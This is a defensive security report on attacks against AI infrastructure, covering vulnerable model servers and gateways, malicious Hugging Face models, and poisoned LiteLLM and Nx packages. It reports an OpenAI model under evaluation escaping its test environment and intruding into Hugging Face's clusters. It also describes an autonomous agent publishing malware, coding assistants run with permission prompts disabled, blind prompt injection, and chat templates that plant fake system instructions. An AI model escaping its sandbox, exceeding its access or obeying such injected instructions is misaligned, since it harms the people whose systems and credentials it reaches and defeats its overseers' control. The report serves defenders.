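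Strangers search for these servers. Hackread's *Hackers Launch Over 91,000 Attacks on AI Systems Using Fake Ollama Servers* reports that honeypots run by the security company GreyNoise recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Most of these sessions barely count as attacks. GreyNoise traced about 80,000 of them to two internet addresses that sent trivial questions over eleven days, apparently to find out which models would respond. *Proof Over Prediction*, by Zenity, which also runs honeypots, describes a more hostile probe that tries to make an Ollama server contact an address the attacker controls. If the server does so, the attacker knows it is vulnerable.

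#### ShadowRay

Ray, which spreads AI work over many machines, was built on a similar assumption, with worse results. A job submitted to a Ray cluster can be any program, and the interface that accepts jobs had no login. When researchers reported this as a vulnerability (CVE-2023-48022), Ray's developer, Anyscale, disputed it because Ray is meant to run submitted code and operators were supposed to keep clusters on a closed network. Anyscale therefore issued no patch, and many security teams never learned that their clusters were at risk.

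In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been submitting jobs to open Ray clusters since at least September 2023. They mined cryptocurrency on the graphics chips and collected database passwords and access tokens for services such as OpenAI and Slack. Oligo called the campaign ShadowRay.

In a second campaign, which Oligo described in November 2025, hijacked clusters attacked other clusters. The intruder submitted a job to an open cluster and used Ray's own scheduling to run it on every machine in the cluster. Those machines then searched the internet for more open clusters and submitted the same job to them. The malware also carried a tool for knocking other servers offline, and it limited its processor use so that the owners would be less likely to notice. The campaign turned captured AI infrastructure against others, but the attacker used the clusters as computers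 and did not need the models on them. Any software that runs jobs for strangers could have spread the malware this way.

Oligo counted more than 230,000 exposed Ray systems in 2025, up from a few thousand the year before. An open cluster with no login will run anyone's job, so an exposed Ray system is more likely to be exploitable than most exposed software. But internet scans also pick up honeypots, and nobody can lawfully run a program on every machine to confirm that it is exploitable. Ray has had a login feature since late 2025, but operators have to turn it on.

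### Messages that run code

Machines that run a large model together constantly exchange data. Many model servers handle this with ZeroMQ, a messaging library, and pickle, a Python format for turning objects into bytes. A pickled message can include an instruction to call a function when the receiver opens it, so the sender can make the receiver run code. This is harmless if only trusted machines can send messages. Several model servers were designed on the assumption that this was true, and did not check who sent a message.

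Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traces how the mistake spread. Oligo found it in 2024 in Meta's Llama Stack, then found nearly identical code in other companies' servers. Developers had copied files from one project to the next. The vulnerable file in SGLang, a widely used model server, begins with a note that its developers adapted it from vLLM, and Modular's Max Server borrowed from both. The projects responded differently:

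| Software | CVE number | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON, a format that carries only data |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default |
| Nvidia TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Made each message prove that its sender knows a shared secret |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with another data format |
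| SGLang | none at the time | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | none | No fix |

Oligo, which sells software for detecting such attacks, calls the vLLM flaw critical, but according to vLLM's advisory, it affected only an older engine that was already off by default, and only when that engine ran across several machines. The attacker also had to control the main machine first, or impersonate it on the local network. The maintainers decided not to fix the old engine and told users to keep it on a secure network.

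Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet. The first bytes of a connection identify ZeroMQ but not the program using it, and plenty of software unrelated to AI uses ZeroMQ. Oligo says some connections clearly belonged to working model servers but doesn't say how many, so the total is of little use for estimating how many servers an attacker could take over.

SGLang's developers have fixed the flaw one connection at a time, and more cases have kept appearing. In March 2026 CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the reporting of software flaws, announced two more cases of unsafe pickle messages, which version 0.5.10 fixed. It later described another in the part of SGLang that generates images and video. At that point there was no patch, and the maintainers had not replied. CERT/CC then reported another in an optional backup system. Meta's solution, to stop using pickle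 for these messages, takes more work at first but removes this kind of flaw from all of them.

### Memory errors

Operating systems load programs at random places in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite a program's memory doesn't know which address to target. A wrong guess usually crashes the program. The attack on vLLM known as CVE-2026-22778 gets around this by combining two flaws.

First, the attacker sends vLLM a broken image. The image library produces an error message that contains a memory address, and vLLM returns the message to the attacker. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the leaked address cuts the number of memory locations the attacker would have to try from 4 billion to about eight.

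The attacker then sends a link to a specially made video. OX Security explains that vLLM decodes video with the OpenCV library, which includes an old copy of FFmpeg. One of FFmpeg's decoders can write past the end of the memory set aside for it. The attacker can use this flaw and the leaked address to run commands on the server.

vLLM requires no API key by default, and setting one would not have protected against the attack. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) reports that one of the server's endpoints processed the video before checking the key. The flaw affects only servers running a model that accepts video, so a count of all vLLM servers would greatly overstate the number at risk. Version 0.14.1 fixed the problem, in part by removing memory addresses from error messages.

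Ollama had a memory-reading error because it did not check the size that a model file stated for each block of weights. An attacker could upload a file that held one kilobyte of weights but stated a size of one megabyte, then have Ollama convert it to a more compact format. Ollama would read the missing 999 kilobytes from whatever came next in its memory and save them as part of the new model, which the attacker could then have Ollama upload to his own server. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, the leaked memory may contain API keys, the hidden instructions given to models, and other users' conversations.

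According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), Ollama 0.17.1 checks a file's stated size against its real size before reading it. GCVE (2026), another vulnerability database, gives 25 February as the date the flaw became public, but the CVE entry did not appear until 4 May. A company that relies on CVE numbers to decide what to patch would have had no notice of the flaw for almost ten weeks.

Reports of the flaw often cited large numbers. Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-7482 in Ollama Exposes 300,000 AI Servers to Memory Leaks* counts all Ollama servers on the internet, including those already upgraded and those with no secrets in memory. On the day the CVE entry appeared, CISA recorded no known attacks using the flaw.

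### LiteLLM, where one break-in opens many accounts

An intruder on a LiteLLM gateway can get the company's accounts with every AI provider it connects to, whereas an intruder on a model server gets one model and its users' conversations. According to *CVE-2026-42208* (Clark, 2026), a report from the security company Sysdig, the gateway's database often holds an OpenAI key with a monthly limit of tens of thousands of dollars, an Anthropic key with administrator rights and a credential for Amazon's AI service. The virtual keys that LiteLLM issues to staff work from any internet address by default, so a thief can use them from outside the company's network.

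In 2026, attackers targeted several flaws in LiteLLM within a few months. A criminal group also published a poisoned copy of the software in March.

#### The database flaw

When a request arrives, LiteLLM looks up the caller's key in its database. Affected versions pasted the key into the text of the database command. A caller could send a "key" containing punctuation that ended the quoted value, followed by more database commands, and the database would run them. This SQL injection flaw was especially damaging because the caller didn't need a real key.

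LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaffer, say in *Security Update* that the attack worked "under certain conditions", while Clark writes that anyone who could reach the gateway could carry it out. The project's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-391* (2026), says that people who can't upgrade can turn off error logging as a workaround. This suggests that the vulnerable lookup happened while LiteLLM was logging a failed request. If so, a gateway with error logging turned off was safe from this attack, which would explain the founders' qualification. Version 1.83.7 sends the key to the database separately from the command, so the database can't run the key as part of the command.

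Sysdig's headline figure is that the first attack came 36 hours after disclosure. The clock started when GitHub added the advisory to its global database, which feeds most automatic alerts. LiteLLM had published the advisory on its own page four days earlier:

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event | Time until the first attack Sysdig saw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 April, 21:14 | LiteLLM publishes the advisory, with a fixed version already available | 5 days 7 hours |
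| 24 April, 16:17 | GitHub adds it to its global database | 36 hours |
| 26 April, 04:24 | Sysdig records the first attempt | |
| 8 May | CISA lists the flaw as one that attackers are using | 12 days after the attempt |

CISA gave federal agencies three days, until 11 May, to fix it, according to NIST. An operator who waited for the listing would have been open to attack for almost two weeks.

Attackers can move even faster. *Zenity Labs Reveals How Attackers are Weaponizing Enterprise AI Infrastructure*, a Zenity press release carried by The Agile Brand Guide, reports hundreds of attempts to exploit a different LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-40217, on the day the patch came out. Patches to open-source projects are public, so attackers can use them to locate the flaw.

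The attacker Clark watched knew the software. He targeted only the three tables that hold secrets, which contain virtual keys, provider credentials and the gateway's settings. When a table name in lowercase returned nothing, he tried again with LiteLLM's unusual capitalisation. He then moved to a second internet address and sent a similar series of requests within 25 seconds, so he was almost certainly running a script. Sysdig saw no sign that he obtained or used any keys.

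An attacker who read the database might still not have obtained usable provider keys, because LiteLLM normally encrypts the ones it stores there. The decryption key is usually in the gateway's environment, the settings that a program receives when it starts. An intruder who can run commands on the gateway can read both the encrypted keys and the decryption key.

#### The test that ran any command

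CVE-2026-42271 is a flaw in how LiteLLM tests connections to MCP servers. Users can test a connection before saving it, and if the server is a local program, the test starts it. LiteLLM ran whatever command the request contained. It required a valid key but, according to NIST's *CVE-2026-42271 Detail*, did not check the user's role. Anyone with a key, even one given to an intern for asking a chatbot questions, could therefore run any program on the machine that held the company's provider keys.

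Version 1.83.7 also fixed this flaw. According to Rescana's *Active Exploitation Alert*, it allows only administrators to use the test. For operators who couldn't upgrade, LiteLLM advised blocking the two addresses that run the test, in guidance reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-v4p8-mg3p-g94g* (2026).

With a second flaw, attackers no longer needed a key. LiteLLM is built on Starlette, a toolkit for web services. A web request gives the name of the site and the path of the page separately, and Starlette joined them to reconstruct the full address. X41 D-Sec's *Request Host Header not Validated in Starlette* reports that Starlette didn't check the site name, so an attacker could hide a different path inside it. A security check that relied on the reconstructed address would treat the request as one for a public page, while Starlette delivered it to the protected page. Horizon3.ai's *CVE-2026-42271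 Chained with CVE-2026-48710* (2026) confirmed on 1 June that combining the two flaws let anyone who could reach a vulnerable gateway run commands on it.

Horizon3.ai and Rescana both say that LiteLLM 1.83.7 also updated Starlette. That update can't have included the fix for Starlette's flaw, because LiteLLM 1.83.7 was out by April and Starlette released its patch on 21 May. Operators who upgraded LiteLLM early were protected from this combination but still needed to update Starlette separately, since its flaw can undermine other checks.

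CISA added CVE-2026-42271 to its list on 8 June. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* reported that nobody had then confirmed that attackers were combining it with the Starlette flaw. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* later wrote that outside researchers had linked the combination to Qilin, a ransomware group. The link to ransomware needs better evidence, because a GCVE entry lists the vulnerability's use in malware as unknown. Its use to install mining software is better established, since Wiz recorded it on its own honeypots.

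#### What intruders did next

Microsoft's August 2026 account follows one LiteLLM break-in from start to finish. Microsoft is highly confident that the intruder came in through the exposed gateway and considers the evidence consistent with the two combined flaws. He then worked through the machine:

1. He read the gateway's environment and sent himself the provider keys, the master key and the password for the database.
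2. He downloaded a program and ran it under a name that looked like a normal system service.
3. He looked for rival mining software, removed its scheduled tasks and prepared the processor for mining.
4. He used the stolen password to open the gateway's database, which ran on Microsoft's cloud, and copied the model settings and virtual keys.
5. He added his own key for remote login, so that he could return.

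Upgrading LiteLLM after the fifth step would have fixed the vulnerability but would not have removed the intruder. Moving the database to another machine gives little protection if the gateway keeps the password where any program it starts can read it, as the fourth step shows.

Wiz saw similar behaviour on its honeypots, which imitated LiteLLM, Ollama and several agent frameworks. Some attackers took LiteLLM's master key from the running program's memory, since it wasn't in any file on disk. Others tried the default master key, which some operators never change, and asked the model to name itself. Attackers can use the answer to learn which provider they have reached and whether the account is worth using.

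One intruder who exploited the MCP test used a program that replied as a real MCP server would, so the test appeared to succeed while a miner ran in the background. Wiz also saw attackers exploit CVE-2026-59822, a LiteLLM flaw that its own researchers had found. If a caller sent an invalid login token to the MCP part of the gateway, even one a single letter long, LiteLLM treated the caller as a user with no restrictions.

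Wiz's study is good evidence that some criminals have learned how LiteLLM works internally. It can't show how common they are, because Wiz doesn't report how many attacks it recorded or how many attackers were behind them.

### Agent and workflow platforms

The other two break-ins that Microsoft investigated hit programs further from the model. One was the document tool RAGFlow, and the other was Kestra, which runs automated workflows, many of them unrelated to AI.

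| | LiteLLM | RAGFlow | Kestra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probable way in | Exposed gateway, probably the two combined flaws | Exposed application, exact flaw unknown | A flaw that skips the login (CVE-2026-49869) |
| Secrets | Provider keys, virtual keys, database password | Provider keys as users entered them | Settings of other programs on the machine |
| Mining | Prepared | None seen | Yes |

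In RAGFlow, the intruder first proved he could influence the server by making it fetch a web address he controlled. He didn't run code on it until several days later, so an operator who had noticed the odd request could have blocked him. The code he planted in the settings page reloaded every time RAGFlow started and hid its own errors so that the page kept working normally.

The intruder who attacked Kestra had less to do, because Kestra is designed to run commands. After getting past the login, he created a workflow and Kestra ran it. On that machine, Kestra could also control Docker, which runs programs in separate containers. This let him read the settings of the other containers, where companies often put cloud keys and passwords. He later stored some of what he had collected in Kestra's database, where it would attract less attention than a new file.

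Microsoft writes that the attackers' objectives were strikingly similar. The attackers went after secrets in all three cases, but Microsoft saw no mining on RAGFlow. It doesn't say how many other break-ins it investigated or why it chose these three. Some of the attackers' code had the tidy structure and full comments typical of code written by a model. Microsoft rightly draws no conclusion from this, since careful programmers write that way too.

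An attacker can ask an AI agent to run a command, which gives him a way in that a normal server lacks. Wiz believes that this happened on honeypots running LangChain, Flowise, OpenWebUI and Node-RED, and calls the technique blind prompt injection. The attacker can't see the result of the command, so he asks for one that contacts an address he controls. If the contact arrives, he knows that the agent ran the command, and he can send it instructions to download a miner.

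Wiz didn't capture the prompts, however, but inferred them from the commands it saw run. The Node-RED attacks may have a simpler explanation. Node-RED is a general tool for connecting devices and services. It has no login by default and can run system commands without any AI, so an attacker who found an open instance could have installed a miner directly. An ordinary software flaw would also produce the same kind of contact with an outside address. Prompt injection is plausible for some of these attacks, but Wiz's evidence doesn't establish it.

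### What would have stopped these attacks

Clark, Microsoft and Wiz all recommend logins and keeping AI servers off the open internet. Applied to the cases above, the two measures do not work equally well:

| Case | Would the product's own login have stopped an outsider? | Would keeping it off the internet? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open Ollama servers, including the memory leak | Yes, but Ollama has none, so a proxy must provide it | Yes |
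| ShadowRay | Yes, but Ray had none until late 2025 | Yes |
| ShadowMQ | Yes, if the server checks the sender of every message | Yes |
| vLLM's video flaw | No, one address skipped the check | Yes |
| LiteLLM's database flaw | No, the flaw was in the login | Yes |
| LiteLLM's MCP test | Yes, until attackers could use the Starlette flaw | Yes |
| Kestra | No, the attacker bypassed it | Yes |

Login checks failed most often in the gateways and platforms that had the most to protect. Having a separate proxy check users before they reach the gateway is safer than relying on the gateway's own login, because an attacker then needs a flaw in each of two different programs. Clark recommends a proxy that requires the user's software and the proxy to prove their identities to each other. Such a proxy would have blocked all the LiteLLM attacks from outside, but it would not have stopped an employee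 with a valid key from misusing the MCP test.

The column of yeses for isolation may overstate its protection. The honeypots and the systems that Microsoft investigated were all on the open internet, so these reports could hardly have found an attack that isolation fails to stop. Isolation doesn't keep out an intruder who already controls an employee's laptop, or a malicious instruction in a document that someone inside the company gives to the agent. ShadowMQ's flaws are dangerous once an intruder is on the internal network, because the machines that exchange the messages usually trust everything on their own network.

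Isolation should therefore cover outgoing connections too. A gateway needs to reach little more than its database and a handful of model providers. If the LiteLLM machine had been limited to these connections, the intruder could not have downloaded his program so easily or sent the keys to his own server. Some of the stolen data and status signals went out through internet address (DNS) lookups, which many firewalls allow without inspection, so Microsoft advises companies to filter and record those as well.

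Short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do with them. An ordinary provider key works until someone cancels it, but a gateway that reaches its models through a large cloud company can instead use temporary credentials, which typically expire within hours. Someone who copied one from Ollama's memory or LiteLLM's database would have to use it quickly. In RAGFlow, users would have had no credentials to type into the settings page for the planted code to collect.

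Temporary credentials mainly help after a company has removed an intruder, because it doesn't have to find and cancel every key he might have copied. They don't stop an intruder who is still on the machine, since he can request a new one whenever the old one expires. They also don't protect conversations or prevent cryptocurrency mining on the graphics chips.

Many companies will go on using ordinary keys because their providers offer nothing else. Microsoft advises them to give each team a virtual key with a spending limit, which caps how much a thief can spend with that key. But the gateway enforces the limit, and someone who steals the key issued by the provider can send requests to the provider directly, so the company needs to set a limit with the provider too.

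## Malicious models, datasets and packages

Even a gateway or model server that is closed to the internet needs models and code from outside. Companies get models and datasets from Hugging Face, Python packages from PyPI and JavaScript packages from npm, and almost anyone can publish on these sites. An attacker who publishes a malicious file there doesn't need to find a flaw in a victim's server, because the victim downloads the file and runs the attacker's code.

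### How opening a model runs a program

A model file only needs to hold numbers, but for years people usually shared models built with PyTorch, the most popular training toolkit, as pickle files. As in the ShadowMQ flaws, a pickle can specify a function for Python to call when it opens the file. An attacker can choose one that runs system commands. Python will then call it while loading the weights, and the model may work normally afterwards.

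Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch by default accepts only the short list of functions it needs to rebuild weights when loading a model file. This blocks ordinary malicious pickles, but not on machines that run an older version or where someone has switched the restriction off to load an old model.

Custom code is a second route for attack. Hugging Face's transformers library contains the code for well-known architectures, but a model with a new architecture needs its own Python files. The model's configuration file points to them, and the library runs them before it reads any weights. The user must first allow this through the `trust_remote_code` setting. Unless they also specify a version, this permission covers whatever files are in the repository when they download it.

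The safeguard has also had bugs. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three in Hugging Face's library for image generators. Each let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it. Almost two months earlier, *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) described another Hugging Face flaw that let malicious models run code.

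Datasets had the same problem. According to trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume*, a dataset could include a Python loading script, which Hugging Face's datasets library ran when a user opened the dataset. Hugging Face gradually restricted these scripts and removed support for them from the library in 2025.

### What weight-only formats leave open

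Hugging Face developed safetensors as a replacement for pickle. A safetensors file lists the shape and position of each of the model's tensors (blocks of numbers), followed by the numbers themselves. The format has no way to specify a function to call, so loading a file can't run code unless the software loading it has a bug.

People who run models on their own computers often use the GGUF format, which also has no function calls. But each GGUF file includes a chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation into the exact text the model reads. Safetensors models have one too, in a separate file. Programs such as llama.cpp run the template in a restricted engine that can't reach the operating system, but an attacker can still use the template to add hidden instructions to the conversation.

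| What an attacker can use | Pickle | GGUF | Safetensors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A function call in the weights file | Yes | No | No |
| Spare bytes that the loader ignores | Yes | Yes | No, the loader rejects the file |
| A poisoned chat template | Yes, in a separate file | Yes | Yes, in a separate file |
| Custom Python code loaded with the model | Yes | Not in llama.cpp | Yes |
| Weights trained to misbehave | Yes | Yes | Yes |

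Attackers have used both openings in GGUF. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a 26 November scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two attackers. When a trigger phrase appeared, one attacker's template inserted a fake system instruction for any agent with command-line access to download and run a script.

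The other attacker, Mir2k, appended a Windows remote-control program to two model files, after the last tensor, in a part of the file that loaders never read. Days later he changed the templates so that the model began every answer with a command for the user to run, which would extract and start the hidden program. Düzgün found no earlier report of this combination, although researchers had demonstrated both parts separately.

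The "2400+ victims" in the title are 2,428 downloads, and Düzgün acknowledges that the number of people may be lower. The number infected is probably much lower. Mir2k activated his templates only on 26 November, one day before Düzgün took the download count, so most people presumably downloaded his models while the program was still dormant. Even after that, a user had to copy a strange command from a chatbot's answer and run it to be infected.

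### The fake privacy filter

In the spring of 2026 an attacker got by without any trick in the file format. OpenAI had published a model called Privacy Filter, and he put up a copy of its description on Hugging Face under the name Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The one important change was an instruction to download the repository and run a program in it. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes what happened next:

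1. The program printed fake training output, so it looked like an ordinary model loader.
2. A function with a name suggesting that it checked the files fetched a command from a public text-sharing site. The attacker could change the command without touching the repository.
3. On Windows, the command downloaded a second program, which asked for administrator rights and told Microsoft's antivirus to ignore the final one. On Linux and macOS this step failed silently.
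4. The final program collected browser passwords and login cookies, Discord accounts, cryptocurrency wallets and remote-login keys, took screenshots, and sent everything to the attacker.

HiddenLayer, a security company, found the repository on 7 May. By then it had become the top trending model on Hugging Face, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks these numbers were almost certainly inflated. All but ten of the accounts that liked the repository had names that fit one of two machine-made patterns, such as a first name and surname followed by three digits. Nobody has published a count of infected machines.

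Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account that used nearly the same loader. These repositories had been online since 24 April without the fake popularity, and imitated releases of well-known models such as DeepSeek and Qwen.

PyTorch's restrictions and safetensors did not protect the victims, because they ran the program themselves. Stolen cookies made the theft worse, since a thief can use them to get into logged-in accounts without a password or second factor. HiddenLayer therefore advised victims not to log in to anything from the computer until they had wiped it, and to change every credential that had been stored on it.

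### Poisoned packages

#### LiteLLM

Unlike the fake privacy filter, which had to attract new users, TeamPCP's March 2026 attack on the LiteLLM gateway reached people who already used the software. According to SiliconANGLE's *Forcepoint details TeamPCP supply chain attack* (2026), the group published two malicious versions on PyPI, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, without breaking into the project's source code, so reading the code on GitHub would not have revealed the attack. LiteLLM's developers believed that the attackers had obtained the project's publishing credentials through Trivy, a security scanner that the project used to make its releases safer and that the group had already compromised.

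Version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM ran the malicious code when a program loaded the package's proxy. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs every time it starts, so once the package was installed, any use of Python ran the code. PyPI blocked the releases within hours, but many companies' build systems automatically install the newest version of every package and could have installed them by then.

Mercor, which recruits experts to help train AI models, confirmed that it was one of the victims. Most of the larger numbers are for TeamPCP's whole campaign, in which LiteLLM was one of several targets. Authorities put the number of stolen credentials at more than 500,000 (Underhill, 2026, *Two Arrested in Australia Over TeamPCP Supply Chain Attacks*). *Shai-Hulud hackers* (Cluley, 2026) names OpenAI among the victims of the wider campaign, which included a worm that spread itself through open-source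 packages.

Australian police arrested two men from Western Australia, aged 21 and 23, on 26 August. Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* reports that the younger man faces eight charges, including supplying data for computer offences and dealing with proceeds of crime worth at least $100,000. The police allege that the syndicate robbed thousands of businesses. The police didn't name the men, but KrebsOnSecurity (2026) learned the younger man's identity in June and had been in contact with him since.

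Even after the arrests, stolen credentials that their owners haven't cancelled still work for anyone who has a copy, which may include TeamPCP's partners.

#### Nx

Red Canary described the s1ngularity attack, which began on 26 August 2025 with Nx, a JavaScript build tool with millions of weekly downloads. Attackers used a stolen publishing token to release poisoned versions of Nx on npm, and these versions stayed available for a little over five hours. npm runs a package's installation script automatically, so installing a poisoned version was enough to start the malware.

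The script collected GitHub tokens and other keys by itself. It also checked whether the victim had Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Amazon Q, which are command-line coding assistants. If so, it started them with permission prompts turned off and told them to list files that might hold wallets or secrets. It then posted the lightly encoded results to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account, where anyone could copy them until GitHub intervened.

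Wiz counted about 1,700 users whose secrets leaked this way. Over the next few days, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make more than 6,700 private repositories public.

The assistants were not essential, since a conventional script can search a disk for wallets. They were useful because they already had access to the victim's files and could search from a plain-English description, which left less suspicious code for a scanner to find. But they were unreliable, since some refused the request. Most of the known damage came from the GitHub tokens, which the attackers' script found without AI.

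### ARTEX publishes a model

On 24 November 2026 the security company JFrog reported finding an agent that published malware on Hugging Face and infected itself (summarised in ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys*, 2026). The agent, running on the offensive agent framework ARTEX, uploaded a fake model called llama-3.2-1b-tuned that used three of the routes described above: custom Python code, two malicious pickle files, and a chat template designed to break out of its sandbox.

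The payload collected the settings of the machine that loaded the model, which often include passwords and API keys. It also took any token for Kubernetes, the software that manages programs across a group of machines. It then uploaded the stolen data as a new file to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. On a company's network, this upload looks much like normal traffic to a site the company already uses.

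The agent's own test run set off the payload fourteen seconds after the upload. The stolen file that appeared on Hugging Face contained the agent's API key, database password and task list. It also showed that the agent was using GPT-5.4 through a reseller and running a phishing server. These details made JFrog highly confident that the attack came from ARTEX. They are better evidence than the style of the code would have been, but they don't identify the person who gave the agent its orders.

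The account then uploaded nine malformed repositories, apparently to test how a loader would handle them. Five hours after the first model, it published a second model that contained no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The attack was entirely in the custom Python code, so a pickle scanner had no files to inspect. The second payload looked for folders and databases that seem to belong to one model-serving platform, so the attacker may have had a specific victim in mind.

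Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day. JFrog found no data stolen from real victims in them. This doesn't quite prove that nobody loaded the models, because a machine that ran the payload but couldn't write to Hugging Face would have left no trace there.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Four months earlier, an intruder had broken into Hugging Face itself using a malicious dataset, which the company's servers processed automatically. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that the dataset ran code in two ways. The company's fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July. According to a summary of it by the security software company Elastic, only one of the two routes ran code. The other used HDF5, a scientific data format in which a file can refer to data stored in another file. The dataset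 referred to files on Hugging Face's server, and the loader returned their contents, including secrets. A format that can't run code can therefore still leak data if the loader follows such references.

The second route was a template in the dataset's configuration, which the server ran as code. The intruder then took control of the underlying machine, collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud and clusters, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. According to Elastic, the intruder took about 17,600 actions from roughly 9 to 13 July. The intruder was an OpenAI model under evaluation that had left its test environment. OpenAI disclosed its models' involvement on 21 July (Fortune, 2026).

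Hugging Face confirmed that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no tampering with public models or datasets, or with its own software packages. Tampering with these would have been far more serious, because many companies load files from the site. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

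After an AI system that sorts security alerts flagged the attack, the staff wanted to use language models to reconstruct it from more than 17,000 log entries. They first tried leading commercial models through their APIs, but the providers' safety systems blocked the requests because the logs contained many real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, one of the Chinese companies that US agencies accuse of copying American models. They ran it on their own machines and finished the analysis in hours, which they said would normally take days.

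The Stack points out that Hugging Face did not name the models that refused. It also quotes Anthropic, which had admitted two weeks before the incident was disclosed that it deliberately set its cybersecurity filters to block some requests that were probably harmless. A filter that checks only text can't easily distinguish an investigator who pastes in an attacker's commands from an attacker who wants help with them. Loosening the filter for everyone would help both of them. Providers could instead verify defenders' identities in advance, but this is little help to a company that applies during a break-in.

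Hugging Face recommends having a capable model ready to run on one's own machines, which also keeps the attacker's data and any stolen credentials in-house. This is easier for a company that hosts models than for a small business without spare graphics chips. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* suggests a cheaper option, testing the usual hosted model on real malicious files before an emergency.

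### Which defences work

#### Scanning

Hugging Face and several security companies scan uploaded files for known signs of malware, so attackers look for what the scanners miss. Hive Security notes that some attackers packed their pickle files in a 7z archive instead of the usual ZIP, which defeated a common scanner. Mir2k compressed one copy of his program so that antivirus software wouldn't recognise it. In the other file, he put half a megabyte of filler after the program, which hid it from scanners that read only the end of the file.

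False alarms are the other difficulty. If a scanner wrongly flagged just one in a thousand of Hugging Face's 3.27 million model repositories, its operators would have more than 3,200 false alarms to check, whereas Düzgün's scan found five real cases.

Malware on Hugging Face is more common than Düzgün's results suggest, since Düzgün looked only for particular tricks in GGUF files. JFrog, which sells scanning software, reported 495 malicious models there in its 2026 review, according to BriefGlance's *JFrog Report Reveals Surge in Software Supply Chain Attacks*. JFrog also warned that 53% of organisations run models from sources where researchers have found malware. Hugging Face is presumably one of those sources, so this figure mostly reflects how many organisations use Hugging Face.

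Rebuilding a file can be safer than scanning it. Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, copies the weights into a new GGUF file and leaves out the spare bytes, so it removes a program hidden there without having to detect it. Rebuilding can't remove a backdoor that someone has trained into the weights.

#### Signing

A publisher can sign a file with a secret key, and anyone can then check that the file came from the holder of that key and hasn't changed since. A company's software would have rejected the fake privacy filter if it accepted only models signed by OpenAI. Accepting any valid signature would not have been enough, because a signature doesn't show that the signer is honest, and the attacker could have signed the model as Open-OSS.

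A signature also gives no protection if the attacker can sign as the publisher, as TeamPCP might have done after stealing LiteLLM's publishing credentials. Signing a record of how the package was built, including the source code version used, is safer. TeamPCP's versions were not built from LiteLLM's public code, so a check against such a record could have exposed them. But the check protects users only if their installer rejects packages that lack a record, and most installers accept them.

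#### Pinned versions

A company can pin a package or model by fixing the exact version it uses, preferably with a hash. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A company that had pinned LiteLLM 1.82.6 would not have installed TeamPCP's code. Pinning would also have kept Mir2k's later template away from anyone who had already chosen a version, but it would not have protected them from the hidden program in the file. If a model comes with custom code, pinning means that the user's permission to run that code covers only files they have had a chance to read.

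Pinning a package to one version also keeps that version's flaws, so someone has to keep choosing new versions. LiteLLM 1.82.6 was safe in March, but it had the database flaw that attackers began to exploit in April and that the developers fixed in 1.83.7.

Waiting a few days before installing a new release is a reasonable compromise. The poisoned versions of Nx and LiteLLM were available for only hours, and Hugging Face removed ARTEX's models on the day they appeared. But a three-day wait would not have blocked the six earlier repositories that HiddenLayer found, which had been online for almost two weeks. Urgent security fixes need an exception, since attackers sometimes exploit a flaw on the day the fix comes out.

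#### Isolated loading

Isolation can limit the damage from a malicious model even if nobody recognises the malware. A company can load an unfamiliar model on a machine that holds no passwords or keys, can't control other machines and has no internet connection. A malicious model may still run its program there, but there will be little to steal and nowhere to send it. ARTEX's payload needed both secrets in the machine's settings and permission to write to Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup recommends letting model servers download from the site but blocking uploads, which few of them need.

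Both protections were insufficient on Hugging Face's dataset servers. Servers that open strangers' files should be among a company's least trusted machines, but these held secrets and could be used to reach the cluster's credentials.

The isolation has to cover DNS lookups too. The security company Check Point found that ChatGPT's sandbox for running code blocked web traffic but not DNS lookups, according to SANS Internet Storm Center. A program in the sandbox could use the lookups to send out data and receive commands. OpenAI fixed the flaw in February 2026, and nobody has reported a real attack that used it.

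Isolation works well for models because a model only needs to receive and return text. It is much harder for packages such as LiteLLM, which needs the provider keys, and for coding assistants, which need the developer's files. A developer can at least run the assistant in a container that holds one project and no personal keys. If the Nx malware had run inside such a container, an assistant there could have searched only that project.

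## Stolen model access as a resource for attackers

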